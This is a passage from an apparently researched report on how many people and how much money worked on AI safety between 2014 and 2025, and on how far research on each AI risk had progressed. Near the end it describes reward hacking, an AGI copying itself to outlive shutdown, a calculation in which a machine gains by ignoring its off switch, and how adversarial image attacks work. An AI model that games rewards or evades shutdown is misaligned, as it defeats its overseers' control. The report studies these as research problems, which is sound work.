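All these safety figures use the narrow sense, so they leave out most researchers in fairness, security and robot safety. There is no well-known headcount of those groups for 2018, but they must have included far more than 50 people. ETO's figures imply that 3,000 to 5,000 articles on AI safety in the broad sense appeared that year. They would have had thousands of authors, though many would have spent only part of their time on the subject. If people were distributed in the same way as papers, ETO's average for 2018 to 2023 implies that about 1 in 50 AI researchers worked on safety in the broad sense.

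Google Scholar tags give a limited measure of how many people work on AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. However, researchers choose their own tags, so some of the newcomers may have been doing the same work in 2022 under another name.

Company staff are also easy to miss. An outsider can find out who wrote a laboratory's safety papers, but not always which engineers built the experiments or who tested a product before its release. A list mainly of researchers with PhD-level training, like the one from September 2018, would leave out many of these engineers and testers.

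### From 400 to 1,100

The narrow count grew from about 400 FTE in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. The 2022 count included about 300 FTE in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) also estimated 400 FTE, up from an earlier estimate of 300. The 2025 analysis, by the same author as the 2022 count, found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE.

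Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years means growth of

(1,100 / 400)^(1/3) ≈ 1.40,

or 40 per cent a year. Yet the 2025 analysis reports annual growth of only 24 per cent in organisations and 21 per cent in FTE. Both rates cover technical work alone. Technical FTE doubled from 300 to 600, which is 26 per cent a year, while non-technical FTE rose fivefold, or 71 per cent a year. Most of the difference between 40 and 21 per cent therefore comes from policy and advocacy.

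The remaining difference, between 26 and 21 per cent, has to do with how the author estimated past staff numbers. Having no yearly figures, the author assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. The model therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety FTE in 2010, the year it was founded, as well as in 2025. Because the total rises only when someone founds a new organisation, the figures for the early years are too high and the growth rate is too low. One reader who remembered 2015 thought that at most 30 people had worked on existential risk from AI then, against about 50 in the model, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. The fitted rates also cover the whole period from 2010, whereas the 40 per cent covers only the last three years.

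The organisations on the 2025 list that existed by 2018 add up to about 130 technical FTE, so the growth rate since 2018 depends heavily on which starting figure is used.

| Technical safety researchers in 2018 | Basis | Yearly growth to 600 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Spreadsheet of September 2018 | 43% |
| 100 | Transformer | 29% |
| 130 | Model in the 2025 analysis | 24% |

The spreadsheet deserves the most weight because someone compiled it at the time by listing people by name. It may have missed some people, but the model's figure of 130 for 2018 is based on staff numbers from 2025.

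Part of the measured rise in non-technical work comes from counting more organizations. The 2025 analysis includes 48 FTE at the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, which were all founded by 2018 but missing from the 2022 count. AI Now and Ada Lovelace focus more on AI's effects on society than on catastrophe, so including them also broadens what is counted. Some of the growth is real, because governments created the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart after 2022, and these three account for 85 non-technical FTE.

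Careless comparisons can make the growth look even larger. 80,000 Hours describes a 3,000 per cent increase between 2017 and 2025, which would mean only about 35 people in 2017. It took the early figure from its co-founder Benjamin Todd and the later one from the 2025 analysis, which were counts by different people using different lists.

The 2025 total could be too low. A reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the true current figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTE. The author replied that the change of model and the addition of more organisations explained part of the revisions.

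### Estimates from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026, but a new count covers four companies. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published in Mint, reports a search that the London firm Glass.ai did for a Bloomberg columnist. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees.

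Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security and protecting users' mental health, and it counted people on temporary fellowships. It found 119 people at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the 2025 analysis. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said its safety work was spread across all its key teams. If so, a search by job title will miss some of it, and outsiders cannot check how much.

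Estimates for the whole field have become larger and vaguer. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says "only a few thousand people" are working on the most important challenges from AI, including loss of control and the use of AI to seize power. In an undated reply to a reader, Todd was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which were still unpublished.

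### Has the gap in people narrowed?

The best current figure for capability researchers is again a count of authors. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) found 25,677 authors on the 5,823 papers accepted for NeurIPS in 2025, more than Element AI found at all the top conferences of 2018. With 600 technical safety FTE, the ratio is 1 to 43. It can't be compared with the 1 to 450 for 2018, because the NeurIPS count leaves out everyone who published only elsewhere.

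Growth rates give a fairer comparison. A reader of the 2025 analysis estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 and a doubling of machine-learning papers roughly every two years. At that rate, the 10,000 capability researchers of 2018 would have become 63,000 to 105,000 by 2025. With 600 safety researchers, the ratio would then be between 1 to 105 and 1 to 175. That is an improvement if the 2018 ratio was 1 to 200, but if there were 100 safety researchers in 2018, the ratio began at 1 to 100 and has got slightly worse.

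Safety's share of papers at the three main conferences rose much more clearly, from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 6.1 per cent in 2025. The two measures most likely differ because counts by organisation now leave out most of the people writing safety papers. If 6.1 per cent of NeurIPS authors in 2025 worked on safety, that conference alone had nearly 1,600 of them, more than twice the technical FTE on the 2025 list. Many of them would be students or academics who also work on other things.

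A headcount also gives a first-year doctoral student the same weight as someone with twenty years' experience. Jonah Sinick and a co-author, writing for MIRI about the size of the AI field, preferred "quality-adjusted researcher years", which would give more weight to more capable researchers. No such figures exist for safety in 2018, and producing them would require someone to grade the researchers. Budgets are easier to add up, and they also cover computers and support staff.

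## Counting the money

A $3 million grant for three years' work can be counted as $3 million in the year it is announced or as $1 million in each of the three years. The recipient may spend it on a different schedule. Yearly totals for AI safety funding around 2018 depend on the counting method almost as much as on the definition of safety.

### Farquhar's estimate for 2014 to 2017

The best-known early figures are the budget totals in Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. He tried to date the money by when people did the work rather than when a donor announced a grant.

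| Year | Estimated spending | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | – |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 60% |

In 2014 almost all the money went to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. The others had an average of less than $100,000 each. Spending on strategy grew by only about 20 per cent that year, while total spending doubled.

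Farquhar called his forecast for 2017 a very loose guess. He had not asked the new university centres how fast they could hire, and he left out a centre planned by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Company laboratories didn't publish safety budgets, so Farquhar estimated how much time their researchers spent on safety and multiplied it by $300,000 per researcher, a figure meant to include overheads and computing. That is not much more than MIRI's cost of $250,000 per research fellow ($1.75 million for seven).

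Suppose the true cost was $600,000. Farquhar thought that DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, and that OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google laboratory, had between 0.5 and 1.5. If he meant 0.5 to 1.5 at each, the three companies had between 4 and 7. Doubling their cost adds

4 × $300,000 = $1.2 million to 7 × $300,000 = $2.1 million,

and raises the 2016 total to between $7.8 million and $8.7 million. The real change would be smaller, because most of DeepMind's people arrived at the very end of the year. Doubling the least certain number in the estimate therefore adds at most a third.

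The timing of grants matters more. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston, ran the first large grant round for AI safety. According to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, about $7 million went to 37 research teams, with most of the money coming from Elon Musk. Farquhar assumed that the teams spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later, since universities take months to pass money on. If those shares are applied to the full $7 million, the teams spent about $2.6 million in 2016. Counting the whole round in 2015, when FLI announced it, would show total spending of about $10.3 million that year and $4 million in 2016, a fall of more than half in a year when the field was hiring.

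Funders also pass money to one another. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $1,186,000 towards the 2015 round, so that money appears in Open Philanthropy's records, FLI's announcement and the recipients' budgets. Farquhar tried to list each sum once, under the organisation that did the work. For example, he listed an Oxford strategy centre, which Musk and Open Philanthropy funded through FLI, as an FHI project. He warned that he might still have counted some money twice.

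Spending can also rise when researchers change employers but go on doing the same research, and this problem has no easy fix. Several researchers moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost more. Farquhar estimated that moving from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI could raise a researcher's cost in his model roughly tenfold.

### The best figure for 2018

Farquhar feared that funding would fall in 2018, when the grants supporting FHI and the FLI teams were due to end. FLI held a second, smaller round of grants. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, reports ten grants, again with Musk's money. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams had applied for a total of $47 million, so FLI funded about 4 per cent of the amount requested. This is evidence of unmet demand, but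 it does not show how many of the proposals were good.

Little of the $2 million could be spent in 2018. The call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, offered support for up to three years from 1 September. If every team took the full three years and spent its grant evenly, they would spend about $220,000 in the last four months of 2018.

Open Philanthropy had become the main funder by then. Its yearly review, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, reports well over $100 million in grants for 2018, but that total also covers farm animals, criminal justice and other causes, so individual grants are more useful here. Open Philanthropy awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety. It also gave the researcher Carl Shulman $5 million to pass on to others and set aside about $1,245,000 over five years for seven doctoral students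 in machine learning. With FLI's $2 million, these awards come to $21.6 million. That is probably more than the whole field spent in 2018, although most of the money was for later years and some of Shulman's went to other causes.

Budgets give a better total, and MIRI published the most detail. In late 2017, it expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018. In November 2018, it put the figure at $3.5 million, up from $2.1 million in 2017 (MIRI 2018), and it eventually spent $3.75 million. It forecast $4.8 million for 2019, not counting the cost of moving to new offices, and spent $6 million. The move may explain part of the difference.

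MIRI's income would have been a worse guide than its forecasts. Donors gave it about $4.3 million between January and late November 2018 and another $947,000 in the fundraiser that followed, which together came to 40 per cent more than it spent. Donations also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to research. *Timeline of AI safety*, for example, traces several donations in 2017 to people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency.

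The table combines such budgets with estimates for organisations that published none.

| Organisation or source | Spending in 2018, $ million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3.75 | Reported spending |
| FHI | 2.2–4.5 | Half or all of one year's share of the $13.4 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 1.45 | Reported spending |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | 0.8 | Reported spending, nearly all on AI |
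| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 0.5 | Just under half of £789,000 |
| Ought | 0.5 | Reported spending |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and AI Impacts | 0.2 | Reported spending |
| FLI grants of 2015 | 1.1–2.2 | Half or all of the last 32 per cent |
| FLI grants of 2018 and Open Philanthropy's students | 0.3 | Four months' share |
| Safety teams in companies | 3–6 | 10 to 20 people at $300,000 |
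| **Total** | **14–20** | |

The two widest ranges, for FHI and the companies, depend on judgement. FHI's grant arrived during the year and also paid for work on other risks, but FHI also had other income. The estimate for the companies starts from the September 2018 spreadsheet, which listed 37 full-time safety researchers outside MIRI. About ten of them probably worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and several more at FHI, which leaves perhaps 10 to 20 at the company laboratories. At $600,000 each, these company researchers would raise the total to between $17 million and $26 million.

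A central figure of $17 million fits the other evidence reasonably well. Farquhar's series reaches the same figure if spending grew by another 60 per cent after 2017. The figure also works out to between $240,000 and $340,000, including support staff and offices, for each of the 50 to 70 full-time equivalents estimated for 2018. Neither check is independent, because the 2017 figure was a forecast and the company row uses the same headcount.

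The total would be about $1 million higher if it included the Center for Applied Rationality, whose training Farquhar counted. Some of the money it does include paid for research only loosely tied to safety. One project in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* studied "ad hoc teamwork", in which agents that have never met must cooperate without a prior plan. Such research might make AI systems safer around strangers, but it would also make them more capable. Much of what Open Philanthropy's seven students had published by the end of 2018 also had little to do with safety. Each student cost about $36,000 a year, about an eighth of the assumed cost of a company researcher.

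### Money for the wider field

The $17 million covers AI safety in the narrow sense. Money for AI ethics, explanation and robot safety came from other donors and from governments, and nobody seems to have added it up.

Some of the larger commitments are well known. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund began in 2017 with $27 million, much of it for the MIT Media Lab and Harvard. The Leverhulme Trust had promised £10 million over ten years to the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York started a £12 million programme in 2018 on how to show that robots and other autonomous machines are safe. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was paying for a four-year programme on explainable AI and another on assuring the safety of systems that keep learning.

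These amounts cannot be added up to get a yearly figure, because they cover different periods and different things. They also leave out most of the money. A professor who works on fairness or adversarial images is usually funded by a university salary and a general computer-science grant, neither of which is labelled as AI risk funding.

The paper counts allow a rough guess. Assume that each of the 3,000 to 5,000 articles estimated from ETO's figures for 2018 took a quarter of one researcher's year, at $150,000 a year with overheads. Then the cost was

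3,000 × $37,500 ≈ $110 million to 5,000 × $37,500 ≈ $190 million.

The cost per article is an assumption, and half or double that figure would be just as easy to defend. Even at half, the broad field spent several times as much as the narrow one. The estimate does not include ordinary safety engineering for factory robots, most of which manufacturers treat as part of developing a product.

### What capability research cost

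The usual comparison for 2016 sets Farquhar's $6.56 million against about $5 billion in equity deals, the sums that investors paid for shares in AI startups:

$5 billion / $6.56 million ≈ 760.

The resulting ratio is 1 to 760. Equity deals were growing by about 50 per cent a year, which would bring them to $11.25 billion in 2018. Compared with $17 million, that is a ratio of 1 to 660.

Startup equity is a poor measure of research spending, with errors in both directions. A company may take three years to spend the money it raises, and much of it goes on sales staff, marketing and rent. Most startups labelled as AI companies apply existing methods to insurance claims or medical scans, so even their engineers do little capability research. Companies also have a reason to call themselves AI companies when investors are keen on AI. But the figure leaves out universities, government laboratories,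 and the research that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu paid for out of their own revenue.

Other figures have different faults.

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Equity deals in AI startups, 2016 | About $5 billion | Investors' money, for any use over several years |
| DeepMind's costs, 2018 | About £570 million | Everything at one laboratory, including its safety team |
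| Alphabet's research and development, 2018 | $21.4 billion | Engineering for all products, from search to driverless cars |
| US government spending on unclassified AI research, 2015 | About $1.1 billion | Many AI-related fields, including applications and some risk research |

DeepMind's revenue of £103 million plus its loss of £470 million gives costs of £573 million, or about $760 million. That is 45 times the estimate for the whole narrow field. Alphabet's figure would give a ratio of about 1 to 1,260, but nobody knows how much of it was spent on AI. Government announcements are even harder to use. In September 2018 DARPA promised more than $2 billion for AI, but the money was spread over several years, and some of it was for risk research because the program aimed partly to make systems more reliable.

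A fairer method estimates the cost of both sides in the same way. The previous section used a rough figure of 10,000 capability researchers in 2018. At Farquhar's $300,000 each, they cost $3 billion, and the ratio of $17 million to that sum is about 1 to 180. This largely repeats the ratio of people, and $300,000 is too high for doctoral students and probably too low for laboratories that rented thousands of processors. But the method does compare research with research. A ratio between 1 to 100 and 1 to 400 seems more credible for 2018 than the 1 to 760 quoted for 2016.

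The gap was much smaller for risk research in the broad sense. If that research cost $110 million to $190 million, its ratio to the $3 billion was between 1 to 16 and 1 to 27. Those figures depend on assumed costs per article and per researcher, so they give little more than the order of magnitude.

### Spending since 2018

Funding for AI safety, narrowly defined, grew quickly over the next four years. 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective-altruism movement, whose members try to give where a donation does the most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

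Grant databases allow a fuller estimate for 2022. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million. Company safety teams cost roughly $32 million. Small sums from universities and individual donors bring the total to about $120 million.

The Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX awarded another $32 million in grants. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and it isn't clear how many of the grants the recipients received or had to return. Including these grants would raise the year's total by a quarter.

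The figure also counts some re-granted money twice, since about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy. It mixes grants counted on the date of award with company costs counted by the year. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals fluctuate because it often pays for several years at once. In 2021, for example, it gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million for five years. A longer period smooths this out. By May 2024, Open Philanthropy had made more than 240 grants on risks from advanced AI, worth over $370 million.

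The company estimate for this period uses Farquhar's method with higher costs. It assumes that OpenAI had 5 to 20 safety researchers and Anthropic 10 to 40, at $600,000 each, and that DeepMind had 5 to 20 at $400,000. It also includes Conjecture, a smaller company. The cost per person is about twice the salary, but that ratio is uncertain, since total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs experiments on AI models. The total could be anywhere from $19 million to $54 million.

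The contribution of universities is the hardest to estimate. Leaving aside special government programmes, it could have been $220,000 in 2023 if one counts only academics linked to effective altruism, or $64 million, almost 300 times as much, if one includes a discounted share of related work by other academics. The gap reflects the same disagreement about which work is relevant that separated the narrow and wide definitions of safety.

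Governments began funding the field after 2022, and their announcements need to be read as carefully as those of private donors. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for research on safe learning systems over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. The British research funder UKRI offered £117 million in 2022 for doctoral centres in AI, expecting to support at least 500 students. Counting all of that as safety funding would be a serious mistake, because responsible and trustworthy AI was only one of its priority areas, alongside health, farming, defence and the creative industries.

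The new government institutes differ in size. Britain initially gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, whose budget later reached about £66 million a year. The American institute started with about $10 million. The British institute alone has several times the budget the narrow field had in 2018, though it also tests for misuse in chemistry and hacking.

The simplest way to estimate total spending for 2025 is to multiply headcount by cost per person. At $250,000 to $400,000 each, the roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents in the narrow field would cost between $275 million and $440 million. Company staff may push the true figure higher. At $600,000 each, the 373 safety workers whom Glass.ai found at four companies would alone cost about $220 million, although that search used a broader definition.

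Capability spending grew just as fast. Startup equity reached roughly $200 billion in 2025, about what 50 per cent annual growth since 2016 would produce. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, its yearly spending was 30 to 49 times that of the whole narrow safety field.

| Comparison with the narrow safety field | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
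| Startup equity | 560 to 800 times | 450 to 730 times |
| One leading laboratory | 38 to 54 times (DeepMind, all costs) | 30 to 49 times (OpenAI, research and development) |

The ranges overlap, so there is no good evidence that the gap in money narrowed. Safety spending grew about twentyfold in seven years, and the two measures of capability spending grew by almost as much. By contrast, safety's share of papers rose steeply. This may be partly because a safety paper needs far less computing than training a leading model does. Capability budgets now include enormous bills for processors, which a ratio of dollars counts the same way as salaries.

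### What companies do not disclose

Alphabet publishes its total spending on research and development, but not how much of it went to AI or to AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no accounts that separate safety from other research, so any estimate of their safety spending multiplies a guess at the number of people working on it by a guess at the cost per person.

The cost of computing is the largest unknown. A safety researcher who needs a few processors costs little more than a salary, while one who repeatedly retrains a large model could cost many times as much. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024 without publishing how much computing power the team had received.

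Even with better accounts, it would be hard to decide which spending counts as safety. Researchers in safety teams developed much of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, and it helped make chatbots worth paying for. A company could book the same project under safety or product development, and the choice would change its safety budget by millions of dollars.

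## Checking which risks had been studied, in software and in robots

A research field can grow fast while some of its subjects are hardly studied. In Juric and colleagues' searches, research on explanation grew most, while work on systems that resist interruption had barely begun. The total number of papers includes both subjects, so a thousand more papers on explanation would raise it without helping anyone switch off a machine. The total also includes papers on remedies that failed.

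It is more useful to look at how far the work on each risk had progressed. The table places each risk in one of four stages, based on the most advanced work done by the end of 2018. At the first stage, someone had described how the harm could happen. At the second, someone had demonstrated it in a product or an experiment. At the third, researchers had tested a remedy, and at the fourth, people had put it to use.

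| Risk | Furthest stage by the end of 2018 | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair decisions | Remedy in use, in a few products | Agreement on which measure of fairness to apply |
| Job loss | Demonstrated, for factory robots | Measurements for software that learns |
| Adversarial attack | Remedy tested | A defence that survives new attacks |
| Malicious use | Demonstrated, in part | Tests of remedies |
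| Autonomous weapons | Demonstrated, in older automated systems; some national rules | Knowledge of how opposing systems would interact |
| Badly specified goals | Remedy tested, in games and simulations | Tests in everyday surroundings |
| Loss of control of AGI | Named; remedies tested only in simplified models | Any system on which to test them |
| Contact with factory robots | Remedy in use | Cover for robots that learn |
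| Self-driving cars | Demonstrated; remedies tested | Binding rules for prototypes on public roads |

### Unfair decisions and lost jobs

Researchers could study unfair decisions by testing companies' products from outside. Buolamwini and Gebru ran three commercial face-analysis programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The programs misjudged the gender of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM, which made two of the programs, released improved versions the same year.

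Criminal justice raised a harder problem. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They compared its scores with whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not, the program had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, but under 24 per cent of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

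The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low-risk. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly rates high-risk, FPR, is then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a program's positive predictive value is 60 per cent and its false negative rate is 35 per cent in each of two groups. If half of one group reoffends, the false positive rate for that group is 43 per cent. If 40 per cent of the other group reoffends, its false positive rate is 29 per cent. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, nobody can make all three measures equal across the groups. Researchers understood this conflict well by 2018, but a court could not use mathematics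 to decide which measure to choose.

Estimates of job losses depended heavily on method. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford judged by hand whether machines could do 70 occupations, then trained a classifier to extend those judgements to 702. They concluded that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation. In 2016, economists working for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looked instead at the tasks that individual workers do and arrived at 9 per cent. Both figures are estimates of what machines could do, which may differ a lot from what employers will use them for.

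Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Economists had no comparable measurement for learning software, which few firms had used for long, so they could hardly test remedies for the job losses it might cause.

### Attacks, misuse and weapons

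Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list adversarial inputs among the problems of future AGI, because they consider deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, a likely building block for it. By 2018 anyone with some training could reproduce the attack. The attacker calculates for each pixel of an image whether making it lighter or darker would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. Networks add up weighted inputs, so the tiny shifts accumulate. If n inputs each move by ε and the average size of a weight is m, the sum moves by

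ε × m × n.

With 150,000 inputs, a shift of 0.01 and an average weight of 0.01, each pixel contributes only 0.0001, but the sum moves by 15.

Defences had a poor record. In early 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and a seventh in part. A mathematical proof can't fail in this way. Everitt and colleagues describe a 2017 verification method as a breakthrough. It verified the behaviour of networks with 300 nodes in eight layers, but the image classifiers people used were thousands of times larger.

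In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote that deliberate misuse of AI had received less attention than unintended harms such as biased algorithms. They believed nobody had yet analysed it comprehensively. Their report followed a February 2017 workshop in Oxford with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It covers only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years.

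Much of the argument made by Brundage and colleagues concerns the cost of labour. A fraudulent email is more likely to fool someone if it is tailored to them, but studying each victim takes time, so a criminal can reach only a few people this way. A program that writes convincing personal messages would remove this limit. They make similar arguments about drone attacks, targeted propaganda and surveillance. Some of the technology already existed, such as synthetic faces that were nearly indistinguishable from photographs. But their paper relies heavily on illustrative scenarios and leaves open whether attackers or defenders would gain in the long run.

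Brundage and colleagues proposed borrowing methods from computer security, including red teaming (paying people to attack a system before criminals do) and responsible disclosure of weaknesses. These methods had long been used in ordinary software but hardly at all to protect against the misuse of AI. They excluded threats from mass unemployment, from competitors who cut corners on safety, and from conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. They called these threats urgent and left them for further study.

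Automated weapons had already killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which could identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet. A 2012 Pentagon directive required weapon designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. McLean and colleagues found no study of defence among their 16 articles on AGI risk, and suggested that such research was either confidential or not focused on risk.

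*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford, covered many questions, including how such weapons might start or widen a war. Dafoe named four possible sources of catastrophe. AI could help rulers make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow, or lead great powers into war. Superhuman systems might have goals that conflict with human values. Competition might force everyone to keep giving up what they care about to stay powerful. Dafoe sorted the agenda's questions into three groups: what the technology would make possible; how governments, firms and the public would respond; and what arrangements would be best.

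He wrote that "scholarly attention to the AI revolution remains negligible". He was trying to recruit researchers, which gave him a reason to stress neglect, and his agenda deals only with extreme risks, so it hardly covers privacy or the law of driverless cars. But the agenda consists largely of unanswered questions, which is fairly good evidence that researchers had done little more than name the problems. GovAI (2018), the centre he directed, also described the field as "in its infancy".

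### Accidents from badly specified goals

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was the best-known survey of how machines might do harm without anyone intending it. It illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (side effects). If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). Its owners can't answer questions about every object it might throw away, so it must learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). While learning, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits that worked in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

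Research was uneven even within this one kind of risk. In their survey, Amodei and colleagues found a sizeable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, but less on side effects, reward hacking and oversight. They suggested that side effects and reward hacking had been little studied because these problems become serious only when machines are sophisticated and their surroundings are complex.

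Side effects are a good example of why simple remedies fail. One could subtract a penalty for changing the environment:

reward = reward for the task − λ × d(s, s₀).

Here d is the distance between the present state s and the starting state s₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A robot trained this way would also resist changes that people make, for instance by putting back a chair that somebody just moved. The penalty avoids this fault if it instead compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

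Another idea is to penalise a machine's power over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory. But on this measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because it offers two choices.

By 2018 researchers had demonstrated some of these faults and tested remedies. Everitt and colleagues describe a program for a boat-racing game that kept circling and crashing into obstacles because its reward didn't quite match the aim of winning. To avoid writing the reward by hand, one group had people compare short clips of a program's behaviour and trained a second program to predict their preferences. Another group used 15 minutes of human feedback to teach a program the Atari game Bowling.

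Safe exploration had also advanced. A standard learning program makes about a million fatal mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. One team used examples labelled by a person to train a detector that blocks dangerous actions. The detector prevented every fatal mistake in simple settings, but only some in more complex ones. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated environments, tested whether a program could reach its target without causing irreversible changes. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also describes inverse reward design, which treats the given reward as incomplete, and reports that this method avoids side effects "to some degree".

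All these tests took place in games or simulations. A grid of squares contains only the side effects that its designer put there, while an office has thousands of possible side effects that nobody has listed. Everitt and colleagues still considered how to measure a machine's impact on the world a major open question. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and pointed out aspects that such frameworks handle poorly.

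### Loss of control of AGI

Nobody could demonstrate people losing control of an AGI, since no AGI existed, so researchers used mathematical models or weaker systems with similar faults. Everitt and colleagues found the same problems in the research agendas of several groups, including how to give an AGI the right goals, keep it pursuing them, and make it accept correction. Other problems had received less attention. For example, an AGI might start copies of itself on other computers, which could keep running after its operators shut down the original.

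The work on shutdown shows how far the theory had got. One proposal makes the machine uncertain about what its operator wants, so that an attempt to switch it off gives it information. Suppose the machine calculates that an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the operator and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

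If the operator knows which it is and will switch the machine off when the action is bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The machine therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. But if the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e.

At error rates above 30 per cent, the machine does better by ignoring the switch. Researchers disagreed about whether this was a fault, since people might want a machine to ignore a toddler who reaches for the switch. Others had modified standard learning algorithms so that they don't learn to prevent interruptions. None of this work had been tested on a machine able to plan its own escape.

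The journal literature was less technical. Of the 16 articles on AGI risk that McLean and colleagues reviewed, eight were philosophical discussions, five used models, two assessed existing standards or laws, and one was a survey. Of the nine published by the end of 2018, seven were philosophical discussions and two used models. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had worked on both models.

None of these nine articles specified what the AGI would be used for. The only three articles in the review that did were published in 2019 and 2020. McLean and colleagues consider this a significant limitation, because most risk assessment methods need at least some description of a system's tasks and goals. Philosophical argument had left experts such as Nick Bostrom and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreeing about whether people could contain an AGI, though it is a sensible start when there is nothing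 to measure. Much of the technical work described above appeared in conference papers and preprints, which the review left out.

### A fault tree for catastrophe

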